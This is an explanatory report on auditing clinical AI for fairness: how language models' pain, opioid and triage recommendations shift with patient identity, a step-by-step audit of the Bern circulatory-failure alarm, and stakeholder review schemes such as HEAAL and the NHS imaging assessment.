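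Researchers often signal race with a name, which adds another source of error. In the same experiments, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate pain slightly lower for White men, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. The other, Todd Walsh, got about the same ratings as everyone else. If Greg Baker had been the only White male name, the difference would have looked like an effect of race.

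### How far recommendations shift

One of the largest tests, *LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), used 1,000 invented cases of acute pain, half of them in cancer patients. Each case had 34 versions, one that described the person only as "patient" and 33 that added details such as race, gender identity, sexuality, income or housing. Ten models answered ten questions about every version, producing 3.4 million outputs.

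Among non-cancer patients, the models recommended opioids in 38% of cases with no description, 41% of cases with homeless patients and about 36% of cases with low- or middle-income patients. In cancer cases, the rate was 80% with no description and 85% for Black homeless patients. The models also gave homeless patients the highest risk scores, which combine addiction, drug-seeking and failure to follow treatment. It is odd that the models recommended opioids more often for patients they rated as more likely to misuse them.

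The paper also reports that Black homeless patients without cancer had 1.73 times the odds of an opioid recommendation. This is much larger than the odds ratio of about 1.15 implied by a rise from 38% to 41%. Both figures can be correct because the 1.73 comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases. In many cases the recommendation is probably the same whoever the patient is, so the shift is concentrated in borderline ones. The rise of three percentage points is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how many patients would be affected.

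The models' pain scores hardly differed between groups, but this is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems because each case included the patient's own pain rating, which the models may have copied. Young and Matthews removed such ratings from their main tests because, in a pilot, their four models copied the number in 61% to 100% of responses.

A patient's sociodemographic description can matter more when the diagnosis is unclear. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, collected 2,040,000 responses from 12 models on 100 invented emergency cases. The largest shifts were in referrals to mental health services when the diagnosis was ambiguous. The models referred Black transgender women 12.2 percentage points less often than patients with no sociodemographic description, and homeless patients 7.7 points less often.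 The differences shrank when cases included clearer diagnostic information. The models also recommended brain scans 4 points more often for low-income patients.

### Newer models

Progress in language models has not reliably removed these effects. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with 32 different patient descriptions and found no improvement on GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ descriptions, GPT-5 recommended a mental health assessment in every case, while GPT-4o did so in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups. Yet GPT-5 was the least biased model in *FairMedQA* (2025), which uses medical exam questions. Its accuracy differed by 3 percentage points between demographic groups, while the worst model's differed by more than 19. A better model is more likely to find the right answer to an exam question whoever the patient is, but the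 patient's description has more influence on looser judgements, such as whether to suggest a mental health assessment.

The most recent large comparison found little effect of race or sex. In November 2026, Young and Matthews collected 58,080 responses from 17 models on 56 pain cases. They compared White men with seven other combinations of race and sex, and none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in pain rating was 0.17 on a 0-to-10 scale. When they corrected within each model separately, six differences remained significant, all toward higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. Changing the patient's identity changed answers only slightly more often than repeating the same question.

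This doesn't contradict the results from the 3.4 million outputs, where the largest shifts in opioid recommendations involved homelessness, which Young and Matthews did not test. Their evidence is stronger for pain ratings than for opioids, because in a few comparisons they could not rule out a difference of more than ten percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid. They tested Beam, an open model released in October 2026, but most of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models they tested were small or older, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Those companies' strongest models may behave differently.

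The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one model and 93% from another, a difference that a hospital could miss if it looked only for bias.

Tests with thousands of responses can also detect differences too small to matter. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026) analysed 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave women a better prognosis, and the difference was statistically significant but only 0.043 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4 showed no effect of sex.

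Small tests can miss real differences between groups. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a 2026 study of OpenAI's consumer health tool, had 960 responses. According to TechBriefly (2026), the study detected no effect of race or gender but could not rule out clinically meaningful effects. The tool also underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, so even equal results across groups would not have been a reason to use it.

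### Changed answers and biased answers

Emergency departments triage patients, or sort them by urgency. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used real visits to a Boston emergency department to build 9,346 pairs of cases, with invented first names and the patient's gender swapped between the two versions. Five models rated the urgency of each version. The share of pairs with different ratings ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super.

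The share of pairs in which a model changed its rating is a poor guide to which group it disadvantages. Per 1,000 pairs, Nemotron rated the woman as less urgent in about 210 and the man in about 228. Gemini-3-Flash changed its rating in only 11.7% of pairs, but it rated the woman as less urgent in about 67 per 1,000 and the man in about 50. The net difference is 17 or 18 per 1,000 for both models, but it disadvantages men with Nemotron and women with Gemini-3-Flash. Nemotron's ratings are still worrying, because a patient's place in the queue should not depend so heavily on an irrelevant detail. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the clearest bias, rating the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man.

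DeepSeek's ratings still matched hospital admissions almost equally well for men and women, so a calibration check would have missed the bias, as with the health-cost algorithm.

The simplest remedy is to hide the patient's identity. Removing name, age and gender cut Gemini's changed ratings from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to its noise floor of 0.4%, with little loss of agreement with human triage. It also removed DeepSeek's bias, but when Young and Matthews restored age, DeepSeek again rated women as less urgent 1.25 times as often as men. This is a problem because triage staff need to know a patient's age to interpret symptoms such as chest pain, which means something different at 25 and at 75.

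Asking the models to reason step by step reduced agreement with human triage in all five models and increased the number of changed ratings in four. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested ten models on children's emergency cases and found that sensitivity to the description did not consistently fall with size or medical training, so a hospital cannot rely on a larger or more specialised model to reduce it.

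### What identity swaps miss and misread

Swapping the patient's stated race would not have revealed the bias in the health-cost algorithm, because race was not an input. A swap of sex would also have missed the problem with the MELD liver score, which disadvantaged women because it applied the same standard to both sexes.

Changing a patient's stated identity can also miss bias in the rest of the notes. If doctors describe poorer patients in more suspicious language, for example, changing "low-income" to "high-income" leaves that language in place. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) studies details that hint at a patient's circumstances without naming a group.

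Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used swaps to look for bias in past triage decisions. They trained a language model to imitate the decisions in more than 150,000 admissions to a hospital in Bordeaux, then switched the patient's gender in the records. The model gave the female version a less urgent rating about 2.1% more often, which suggests that the staff had done the same. However, nurses also see things they don't write down, such as how ill someone looks. If these differ between men and women, their effect could appear in the model as an effect of gender.

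Changing a patient's stated identity can also make good care look like bias. Omar, Soffer and colleagues compared each answer with the one for a patient whose identity wasn't stated, so they didn't need to know the right treatment. This makes it easier to test a thousand cases, but a different answer isn't necessarily a mistake. A homeless patient may need a different discharge plan because they have nowhere to rest or store medicine. It is much harder to defend recommending a mental health assessment for every patient with a particular sexual orientation, whatever brought them to hospital.

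Researchers could ask clinicians to mark, before the test, the cases in which the patient's identity ought to change the answer. *EQUITRIAGE* excluded some such cases, namely pregnancy-related visits and 22 others that made sense for only one sex. But the remaining cases probably included many young women with abdominal pain. A model that ignored the possibility of an undiagnosed pregnancy would score better on the swap test but be more dangerous to these women.

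## One model followed from principle to record

Hoche and colleagues at ETH Zurich drew their twelve action points from the Bern alarm for circulatory failure, the source of several earlier examples. We can therefore follow one model through all twelve points and see what each decision leaves for an auditor to check.

Most of the counts come from a companion paper, *FAMEWS* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2024), which presents software for auditing medical alarms and includes its full report on a circulatory failure model trained on the Bern data. Both papers report a sensitivity of 48% for neurological patients, 34.6 percentage points below the figure for all other patients, so they almost certainly describe the same model. The model averages the predictions of ten models, each built from decision trees and trained from a different random starting point. The test set had 5,086 patients,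 of whom 1,173 had at least one circulatory failure.

### Choosing the groups and the metric

Under the first action point (A1), developers identify which patients the model may serve badly. The team had no data on ethnicity or socioeconomic status, so it could only warn hospitals that the model might serve some ethnic or socioeconomic groups badly. Because 65% of patients were male and ages varied widely, the team decided to compare sexes and age groups. It also compared patients admitted for different reasons, because blood pressure drugs made the label unreliable for neurological patients. The record for A1 should list these groups, the reason for choosing each, and the groups that could not be tested. Under the framework, developers should also test combinations of characteristics, but the case description includes no such tests.

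Next, developers choose a fairness metric (A2.1). The team chose sensitivity because a missed failure can be fatal. Since the alarm system produces a score every five minutes, its sensitivity can be measured per failure or per five-minute reading. At the threshold of 0.445, the alarm sounded at least once in the 12 hours before about 80% of failures. It flagged only about 20% of all the readings taken in the 12 hours before a failure. Both figures can correctly be called sensitivity, so developers have to record which one they are reporting.

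It should also say how the hospital counts repeated alarms. An earlier Bern system, described in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), stayed silent for 30 minutes after each alarm. A rule like this changes how many false alarms the staff hear.

Developers then compare the groups (A2.2). The team drew 100 bootstrap samples, each the same size as the test set, by picking patients from it at random with repeats allowed. In each sample, it calculated sensitivity for a group and for everyone else. It then took the median of each across the samples and calculated the difference between the two.

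| Group | Patients with a failure | Sensitivity | Difference from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 780 | 79.3% | −2.3 points |
| Under 50 | 127 | 75.1% | −5.6 points |
| Admitted for metabolic reasons | 19 | 71.6% | −8.8 points |
| Admitted for neurological reasons | 92 | 48.0% | −34.6 points |

The record for this step also needs the number of failures in each group, since one patient can have several. Neither paper reports that number.

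### Deciding what to correct

Under A3.1, the team had to decide which gaps to correct. It did not correct the sex gap, which disadvantages men. Hoche and colleagues call this gap statistically significant but small enough that it "could be considered ethically acceptable". They describe it as 23 more undetected failures when comparing 1,000 men with 1,000 women, but that figure is right only if all 1,000 men and all 1,000 women had a failure. About 24% of the men in the test set had one, so the gap is closer to five or six extra undetected failures per 1,000 men admitted.

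The team also accepted lower sensitivity in younger patients, reasoning that they face less risk of serious harm when the model errs. This is plausible, but the record should include supporting evidence, such as death rates by age after a missed failure. Someone who measures harm in years of life lost might decide the opposite.

The neurological gap was too large to leave uncorrected. For the fairness goal (A3.2), the team chose maximin, which means improving performance for the worst-off group as much as possible, because the model performed roughly evenly across the other admission groups. The record should state this goal and the reason for it before anyone sees how the corrected models perform.

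For the technique (A3.3), the team changed the label, raising the blood pressure limit for neurological patients from 65 to 75 mmHg. Sensitivity for these patients rose from 48% to 63.1% and the gap shrank from 34.6 to 18.5 points, with a slight loss for respiratory patients. The team also tried adjusting scores separately for each group and training separate models, but neither helped neurological patients. These failed attempts also belong in the record because they support the team's view that the label was at fault. Adjusting scores to fit a bad label would not be expected to help.

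### The steps that wait for a hospital

The other six action points concern the model in use. The team had no hospital using it, so on these points the case contains advice and predictions rather than results.

| Action point | What the case provides | Record it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| A4.1: document how local patients differ from the training data | A note that this has to wait until a hospital adopts the model | A comparison of local and Bern patients by age, sex and reason for admission, with local figures on ethnicity and income |
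| A4.2: monitor outcomes for under-represented groups | Advice to compare outcomes across social groups | The outcome, the groups, the dates and the person responsible |
| A4.3: document the risks from how staff use the model | A warning about alarm fatigue, and a judgement that over-reliance is a low risk | Each risk and the measurement that would reveal it |
| A4.4: monitor how staff use the model for different groups | Advice only | The share of alarms answered, the time taken and the treatment given, by group |
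| A5.1: adapt the model to local patients | Advice only | A log of versions, with the subgroup tests repeated for each |
| A5.2: instruct users | Advice to train staff | What staff learned about the model's weak spots, and when |

The judgement about over-reliance is doubtful. Hoche and colleagues reason that a false alarm is unlikely to endanger a patient, but staff can also check on a patient less often because no alarm has gone off. For neurological patients, the original model gave no alarm before more than half of failures.

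Hoche and colleagues also recommend comparing how much warning each group gets, and *FAMEWS* reports the figures. For failures that began 6 to 12 hours after admission or after an earlier failure, the median first correct alarm came 158 minutes ahead for neurological patients and 405 minutes ahead for everyone else. For failures that began later, when the full 12 hours of warning was possible, the median was only about half an hour for both men and women. "Up to 12 hours ahead" is accurate as a maximum, but nurses should not rely on getting that much warning.

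### A definition that would have hidden the problem

In their table of definitions, Hoche and colleagues equate equalized odds with equal AUROC, whereas Hardt and colleagues require equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates.

The model's AUROC was 0.023 higher for neurological patients than for everyone else. A hospital that followed the table would have concluded that the model slightly favoured these patients, even though it was missing their failures. The model ranked neurological patients well against each other, but their scores were too low for the threshold. In the 12 hours before a failure, their average score was 0.13, compared with 0.27 for other patients.

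The companion paper lists sensitivity and false positive rate beside AUROC under equalized odds, so the table may just be carelessly abbreviated. The team found the gap because they used sensitivity.

### A significance test that rewards more computing

Hoche and colleagues use the Mann–Whitney test, which measures how consistently the values in one set exceed those in another, to decide whether a gap is significant. For the sex gap, they compare the 100 bootstrap sensitivities for women with the 100 for men. The test treats each value as an independent observation, but all of them come from the same patients. Drawing 10,000 bootstrap samples instead of 100 would make the P value smaller without adding any evidence.

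The P value for the sex gap is 6.82 × 10⁻²⁰. The test's formula implies that a random value from the women's group is higher than one from the men's group about 87% of the time. The same 87% would give a P value of around 10⁻¹⁸⁰ with 1,000 samples and about .03 with five.

The 87% is the informative number, and it is fairly weak evidence of a sex gap. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) also uses bootstrap samples to compare models, but it calls a difference significant only if the best model wins in more than 97.5% of samples, or a higher share when there are several comparisons. The sex gap would fail this test. Drawing more samples would measure the 87% more precisely but wouldn't push it towards 100%. The 95% interval calculated from the patient counts, assuming one failure per patient, also includes zero, running from 2.5 points in men's favour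 to 7.1 points in women's.

The test also gives the same P value whenever the piles don't overlap, however far apart they are. With 100 samples in each pile, that value is 1.28 × 10⁻³⁴, the lowest possible. The audit report lists it both for the 34.6-point neurological gap and for a 0.6-point difference in false positive rate between patients under 50 and everyone else.

Other fields have the same problem. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, a paper on brain scans, recalculated each result ten times and found that counting the repetitions as separate observations greatly overstated significance. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* compared pairs of models built to be equally good and found that tests that ignore the overlap between repeated results control false positives poorly.

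The team's main decisions still hold. The neurological gap is real on any reasonable test, with an interval of roughly 24 to 45 points. The sex gap changes from significant but small to small and possibly zero, which strengthens the case for leaving it alone. Conclusions about small groups are affected more. The audit ranks metabolic patients among the three groups with the largest significant gaps in sensitivity, based on 19 patients with a failure.

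### Which failures the new figure counts

Neurological sensitivity rose from 48% to 63.1%, apparently the case's main success, but the two figures may not be comparable. Raising the blood pressure limit also changes which episodes count as failures, and Hoche and colleagues do not say whether both figures refer to the same episodes.

Suppose the old limit identifies 100 failures and the new one adds 100 milder ones. If an unchanged alarm catches 48 of the original failures and 78 of the milder ones, its sensitivity rises from 48% to 63%, even though the original patients get no extra warning. The change could also lower the model's measured sensitivity. Falling pressure passes 75 before it reaches 65, so failures start earlier under the new limit, and an alarm that was just in time before may now be too late to count.

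Settling this would require measuring the sensitivity of both the old and new models against the old failures and, separately, against the new ones. Clinicians would also have to confirm that the new label is better, for example by checking whether neurological patients with raised lactate and a pressure between 65 and 75 go on to suffer organ damage.

The original label is also in some doubt. Hoche and colleagues cite *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021) for the model. That paper built a set of standard prediction tasks from the Bern data and defines circulatory failure as raised lactate plus either low pressure or any dose of one of seven drugs that support the circulation, since such drugs can mask low pressure. The case description leaves out the drugs. If the model used the full definition, a neurological patient with raised lactate who was on one of these drugs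 already counted as being in failure, whatever their pressure. The team would then need to rethink its explanation that the drugs kept patients above the limit, and the new limit would only affect patients who were not on them.

Missing blood tests may also explain part of the gap, and changing the pressure limit would not fix that part. In the companion audit, neurological patients were the admission group most likely to have no lactate measurement at all. Lactate was the model's most important input, and the share of readings the model correctly flagged was 11.5 percentage points lower when a current lactate value was missing.

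If the 18.5-point gap is still between neurological patients and all other patients, sensitivity for the others fell from 82.6% to about 81.6%. With the test set's patient counts, the corrected model would catch about 14 more failures in neurological patients and miss about 11 more in other patients. This is a rough estimate, because it assumes one failure per patient and an unchanged set of failures, and retraining alone can change results by a point. But it suggests that the correction mostly shifted missed failures from neurological patients to others. Maximin permits this, but a hospital should know about it before agreeing to the correction.

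### What an outsider could check

An outside auditor could check much of this, which few commercial products allow. The Bern data are available to researchers, and the code for both the model and the audit is public, so an auditor could, given time, rerun the original model and recalculate every gap in the table above.

Yèche and colleagues split patients at random into training (70%), tuning (15%) and test (15%) sets. They would have preferred to train on earlier patients and test on later ones, but the public data omit admission dates to protect anonymity. The test patients therefore come from the same hospital and the same years as the training patients, ending in 2016.

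The auditor could not find the fairness decision wrong, because the team had not set in advance how large a gap it would accept. Hoche and colleagues decline to set numerical cut-offs because the importance of a gap depends on how many patients it affects, how common the condition is among them and how dangerous an error would be. They also give fairness and accuracy equal weight at the outset, so a conflict between them calls for judgement about patients' well-being. They doubt that legislation will contain effective fairness requirements, because every model has its own biases and the effects of those biases on health are hard to know beforehand.

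These are good reasons not to set one limit for all of medicine, but they don't rule out a limit for this alarm. A limit of 10 points, set before testing, would have led to the same decisions on the sex gap and the neurological gap. It would also have required a decision about the corrected model, which still has an 18.5-point gap and misses 37% of failures in neurological patients. The case doesn't include that decision. The framework does say that hospitals should restrict or reject a model that performs below the standard of care, but applying that rule requires knowing how many of these failures staff would catch without the alarm, which the case doesn't report.

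An auditor also could not check outcome fairness, because there are no outcomes yet. Hoche and colleagues leave that monitoring to whoever uses the model. Such monitoring is possible. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*, an article on HealthManagement.org, reports that an evaluation of the ward alarm CHARTwatch compared predictions, care and outcomes across groups defined by age, sex, homelessness and neighbourhood.

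### A specimen audit record

This record is an illustration, and no hospital has issued it. It covers the original model, before the label change. Entries marked "invented" show the kind of commitment that the published case lacks. The intervals are rough and assume one failure per patient.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | Average of ten decision-tree models; version 1.0 (invented) |
| Purpose | Warn intensive care staff of circulatory failure in the next 12 hours, with a new score every 5 minutes |
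| Data | Inselspital, Bern, January 2008 to June 2016; 5,086 test patients, 1,173 with a failure |
| Label | Lactate above 2 mmol/L and mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. **Open question:** does treatment with circulation-supporting drugs also count as low pressure? |
| Threshold | 0.445 |
| Metric | Share of failures with at least one alarm in the previous 12 hours |
| Claim under test | The 90% interval for each group's gap from everyone else lies within 10 points (limit invented; set before testing) |
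| Sex | Men 79.3%, women 81.6%. Gap 2.3 points (−2 to 6). **Pass** |
| Under 50 | 75.1%. Gap 5.6 points (−1 to 12). **Unresolved** |
| Metabolic patients | 71.6%, from 19 patients with a failure. Gap 8.8 points (−8 to 26). **Unresolved** |
| Neurological patients | 48.0%. Gap 34.6 points (26 to 43). **Fail** |
| Warning time | For failures 6 to 12 hours after admission or an earlier failure: neurological patients 158 minutes, others 405 |
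| Not tested | Ethnicity, income, combinations of characteristics, patients admitted after June 2016 |
| Correction tried | Pressure limit raised to 75 mmHg for neurological patients. Reported sensitivity 63.1%, gap 18.5 points. Not accepted until both models have been tested on both sets of failures (invented) |
| Decision | Do not use for neurological patients; keep their existing checks. Tell staff that silence is not reassurance (invented) |
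| Accepted by | Chair of the patient safety committee, by name, with date (invented) |
| Checked by | A hospital statistician outside the development team, with access to all scores, including those that triggered no alarm (invented) |
| Next check | After 6 months, or sooner if the version, label or threshold changes. The committee must suspend the alarm for any group that fails (invented) |

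## Interviews, workshops and trials of stakeholder review

The specimen record is written for a hospital that has a committee willing to set a limit on the gap between groups and a named person willing to sign for the result. The Bern researchers had neither, so they made most of the fairness decisions themselves. Interviews with people who build, buy and oversee clinical models suggest that many hospitals lack them too. The usual proposal is stakeholder review, in which patients, clinicians, communities or others affected by a model examine it in a structured way and have some power over the decision.

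### What hospital staff told interviewers

The Health AI Partnership, a group of American health systems run from Duke University, interviewed 89 people from ten healthcare organisations and their partners. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) reports that healthcare leaders found it hard to identify and measure how an AI product might affect health inequities. The team could not agree on the best approach, even with help from the 13 experts on AI ethics and bias in the sample. *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* (Sendak, Kim and colleagues, 2024) draws on the same interviews and adds that hospitals check for bias inconsistently and often lack the staff and procedures to evaluate AI. Organisations that join a partnership on AI are probably better prepared than most, so the interviews may understate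 the problem.

Nobody is clearly responsible for the decision either. When data scientists at Duke tried an early draft of the HEAAL framework, they objected to instructions to "engage" a stakeholder and wanted the draft to specify whose approval to seek. Their complaint is reasonable, because a developer can engage a head nurse just by copying her into an email, whereas having to get her approval gives her the power to refuse.

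*A mixed methods formative evaluation of the United Kingdom National Health Service Artificial Intelligence Lab* analysed 1,021 documents and 85 interviews. The government and the English health service launched the lab in 2019 to speed up the safe adoption of AI. The lab contributed to national policy and regulation, but shifting objectives, limited capacity and a poor fit with what health services needed held back wider use. The study was about adoption in general, so it is only indirect evidence on fairness, but a fairness check that relies on a central team is vulnerable to the same problems.

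In *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on a literature review and 20 interviews with NHS staff, clinicians, outside experts and companies that might want NHS images. It found that patients and the public had too little say in existing checks, risk assessments ignored wider effects on society, and developers had no standard way to record and publish their assessments.

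Commercial secrecy makes stakeholder review harder. According to Kim and colleagues, hospitals buy the vast majority of the AI they use from outside developers, and a buyer may never see the training data or subgroup results. Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework* describes the Health AI Partnership's list, which covers five areas, of what hospitals should request and vendors should disclose. A vendor has little reason to comply unless the hospital is prepared to buy another product.

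Sometimes the data do not exist, as with ethnicity and income in the Bern records, and consultation after the model is finished cannot supply them.

### What reviewers can contribute at each stage

Reviewers often arrive too late to influence the choice of problem. The guide from CHAI (2024), a coalition of American health systems and companies, calls for stakeholders to define the problem and look for its causes before the hospital decides whether to buy or build anything. Research practice falls short of this. In their review of fairness work, Liu and colleagues found that even clinicians had little involvement.

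People who know how a diagnosis gets into the records can be especially useful when developers choose the label. Kim and colleagues point out that some conditions, such as chronic kidney disease and mental illness, go undiagnosed more often in disadvantaged groups. Suppose a model flags 100 patients from such a group, of whom 30 have a recorded diagnosis and another 30 have the disease but no diagnosis. The model's positive predictive value appears to be 30% when it is 60%, and a committee that saw only the lower figure might reject a model that could find undiagnosed patients.

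The opposite error also occurs. Kim and colleagues give the examples of suspected child abuse and of behavioural emergencies in which staff restrain a patient. If prejudice leads staff to record these more often in some groups, the predictions of a model that accurately predicts the records will reflect the same prejudice. A social worker or a patient may notice this before a data scientist does.

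Reviewers can also help choose the groups and the metric. Few patients will have a view on equal opportunity versus equalized odds, but many can say whether they fear a missed illness more than an unnecessary treatment. Once reviewers have agreed on a limit for the gap between groups, they need the actual gap in plain numbers. For the original Bern alarm, a facilitator could say that it missed 52 of every 100 failures in neurological patients and about 17 of every 100 in other patients.

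The decision to deploy a model needs a separate review because a fair model can be used unfairly. Kim and colleagues cite an assessment of a model that predicted which patients would miss appointments. The assessment concluded that double-booking those patients would worsen health inequities. Patients who turn up for a double-booked slot have to share it, and those who struggle with transport or time off work would probably get more of these slots. A clinic could instead use the same scores to offer patients lifts.

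Complaints are the hardest part to organise, since patients rarely know that an alarm failed to go off for them. A hospital therefore has to look for missed cases itself, and can ask patients or their families what happened. Relying on complaints would also put the burden on people who are ill and may have little influence.

### HEAAL: a procedure for hospitals

Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle, or HEAAL, is a set of instructions for a hospital that is considering a model. It has 37 procedures for an existing model and 34 for a new one, arranged around eight decisions.

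| Decision points | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Reads the literature, asks clinicians and community members which patients fare badly now, checks local records, and lists the inequities and disadvantaged groups |
| 3 | Sets an equity objective, chooses fairness metrics and writes down the reasons |
| 4 | Designs the way staff will use the model, with help from those staff and from members of disadvantaged groups |
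| 5 | Tests the model in each group on past records, then on current patients |
| 6 | Tells staff and patients about existing inequities and possible biases, and collects feedback |
| 7 and 8 | Monitors whether inequities are shrinking, and updates or withdraws the model if it misses the objective |

The tests on current patients include a "silent trial", in which the model runs on live data without influencing care.

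A project manager and a senior clinician follow the whole process. Hospital leaders, operational managers, frontline clinicians, data scientists, legal or ethics staff, and patients join them for particular procedures. Depending on the step, they may see local records, the training data, census figures, staffing information or interviews.

The hospital's leaders can reject or withdraw a model, but patients cannot. In HEAAL's list of roles, senior leaders "make decisions", while patients "provide insights on their experiences". The leaders also choose the equity objective, which can be as modest as keeping an inequity at its current level. The written reasons for the objective and the metrics therefore matter because an auditor can use them to check whether the hospital lowered its standard after seeing the results.

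### JustEFAB: which gaps matter

McCradden and colleagues published JustEFAB (Justice, Equity, Fairness, and Anti-Bias) in 2023. It covers a model's whole life cycle and draws on medical ethics, research ethics, feminist philosophy of science and theories of justice. For a review group, its most useful idea is "ethically significant bias", a performance gap that would systematically worsen a group's treatment because of its members' identity rather than their clinical needs.

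*Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) applied the parts of JustEFAB that deal with design and ethical decisions. The researchers examined the data behind the models and the training choices, and looked for confounders, which are other differences between groups that might explain a gap in performance.

Reviewers can compare similar patients, as in Pfohl and colleagues' controlled evaluation. Suppose a model misses more lung cancers in women than in men. If the gap disappears among patients with tumours of similar size, there is less reason to call it ethically significant. If it remains, reviewers should look for another clinical explanation before deciding that the model treats women unfairly.

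But a confounder can itself be the result of unfair treatment. If poorer patients have blurrier scans because their hospitals have older scanners, adjusting for scan quality will hide the gap. Whether each factor reflects clinical need or unequal care cannot be settled statistically, so it is a good question for a group of clinicians and patients.

In the lung cancer study, the researchers used JustEFAB to guide their own analysis and recorded it in a published paper, which could not stop a hospital from using a model. To use JustEFAB as a review, a hospital would need to name the people who apply the test, show them the subgroup results and likely confounders, and let them hold back a model that fails. It should also record their reasons for treating each factor as clinical need or unequal care.

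### The assessment for NHS images

The Ada Lovelace Institute designed its assessment for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a proposed NHS database of medical images. Researchers and companies would have to complete the assessment before using the images for research or to train or test a product.

The applicants first fill in a template, which takes three to five hours according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's user guide. They describe the system, the people it will affect, and the best and worst outcomes when it works and when it fails. They then rate each possible harm by how important, urgent, difficult and detectable it is. A data access committee screens the applications, and those that pass go to a workshop of patients and members of the public.

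For these workshops, the NHS would recruit a paid panel of 25 to 30 people who differ in age, gender, region, ethnicity, income, health and access to care. After a two-hour introduction to the subject, 8 to 12 of them would attend each three-hour workshop.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 10 | Introductions |
| 20 | The developers explain their system in plain English |
| 20 | Questions |
| 45–60 | The panel discusses who could benefit, who could be harmed and how |
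| 25 | The panel groups the harms and votes on which matter most |
| 10 | Break, while the developers read the list |
| 25 | The developers ask the panel to clarify its concerns |
| 5 | Close |

While the panel discusses and ranks the harms, the developers may speak only if the facilitator asks them about a technical or factual point. An independent specialist in technology and society helps the panel explore its concerns. A note-taker writes a separate report, which the participants check and the committee receives, so the developers cannot quietly leave out an awkward comment.

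The developers then revise their template and explain what they will do about each harm. The panel reviews these plans over two to four weeks and can say whether it thinks the project should go ahead. The final decision belongs to the committee, which has at least 11 members:

- an independent chair and deputy chair
- five academics, from social science (two), biomedicine, computer science, and law and data ethics
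- two representatives of patient communities
- two members of the NHS AI Lab.

The committee decides by majority vote and can refuse access to the images or withdraw it later. This gives it power over companies that need NHS data, but not over those that can get images elsewhere. The committee also does not decide which products hospitals buy. Many applicants will not have trained their models yet, so it will often have no subgroup results to judge.

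The public record consists of the committee's decisions and successful applicants' completed assessments, with a contact for questions. Refused applicants do not have to publish their assessments, although the committee may release anonymised observations about them. This exemption may encourage candour, but it also hides the most instructive cases, since refusals would show which harms the committee considers serious enough to stop a project.

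### Evidence that review changes anything

HEAAL's published tests examined whether staff could use it. Data scientists at Duke, later joined by a project manager, applied two drafts of it to a model that predicts sepsis in children. The project manager found the work substantial but manageable, and helpful for understanding possible gaps in algorithms. Kim and colleagues do not report that the tests changed the sepsis model or how it was used.

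The tests improved HEAAL. The team put the procedures in chronological order, removed repetition and specified who should take part in each step. They also dropped a section on policy and regulation because no single set of procedures suited every use and every part of the United States. However, Duke had built the sepsis model itself, so these tests provide little evidence of how HEAAL would work with a vendor's product.

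The workshop behind HEAAL provides even weaker evidence. In February 2023, 77 people took part, and 30 of them completed a survey afterwards. On a five-point scale, their average ratings were 4.40 for satisfaction and 4.63 for feeling safe to share their experiences. The organisers had excluded vendors, regulators and journalists and promised not to attribute comments, which probably made it easier to speak frankly. The ratings do not measure whether a model became fairer, and the 47 participants who did not complete the survey may have been less enthusiastic.

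The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged in 2022 that algorithmic impact assessments were largely untested in the public sector. It counted four published assessments from the Canadian government's scheme, with little information about what they had changed. The NHS Transformation Directorate's *Governing the use of data for AI* states that the imaging assessment "is being trialled", including for access to a database of chest images from COVID-19 patients. This shows that the NHS is interested in the assessment, but not that it has affected any application.

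The double-booking case comes closest to showing a changed decision, but Kim and colleagues report what the assessment concluded, not what the clinic did about it.

Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect from the NHS scheme, because applicants complete the same template before and after the workshop. If the committee kept both versions, a researcher could count the harms and safeguards that appeared only in the later one. It would take longer to check whether those safeguards reached the finished product, and longer still to find out whether they helped patients.

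### Objections and replies

A panel of ten people cannot represent everyone a model might affect. If the NHS chose ten people at random, it would have a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of leaving out a group that makes up 5% of the population. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore recommends recruiting for a range of experience and does not expect the panel to be statistically representative. This approach makes sense when the panel's job is to think of possible harms, since one person who has experienced a problem can explain it to the rest. It is less convincing when the panel votes on which harms matter most or whether a gap is acceptable, because a different ten people might vote differently.

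Critics also worry that people are consulted without being given power, and the NHS committee's rules lend some support to this concern. Patient representatives have two of the 11 votes. A valid meeting must include a biomedical expert, a social scientist and the chair or deputy, but it need not include a patient. An applicant with grave concerns about a decision can have it referred to an appeals body, but the rules don't give the panel that right.

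A committee with a veto probably protects patients better than a patients' panel whose advice a company can ignore, but the two can work together. At very little cost, the NHS could require a patient representative at every meeting, let the panel appeal, and make the committee respond in writing to any serious concern it overrules.

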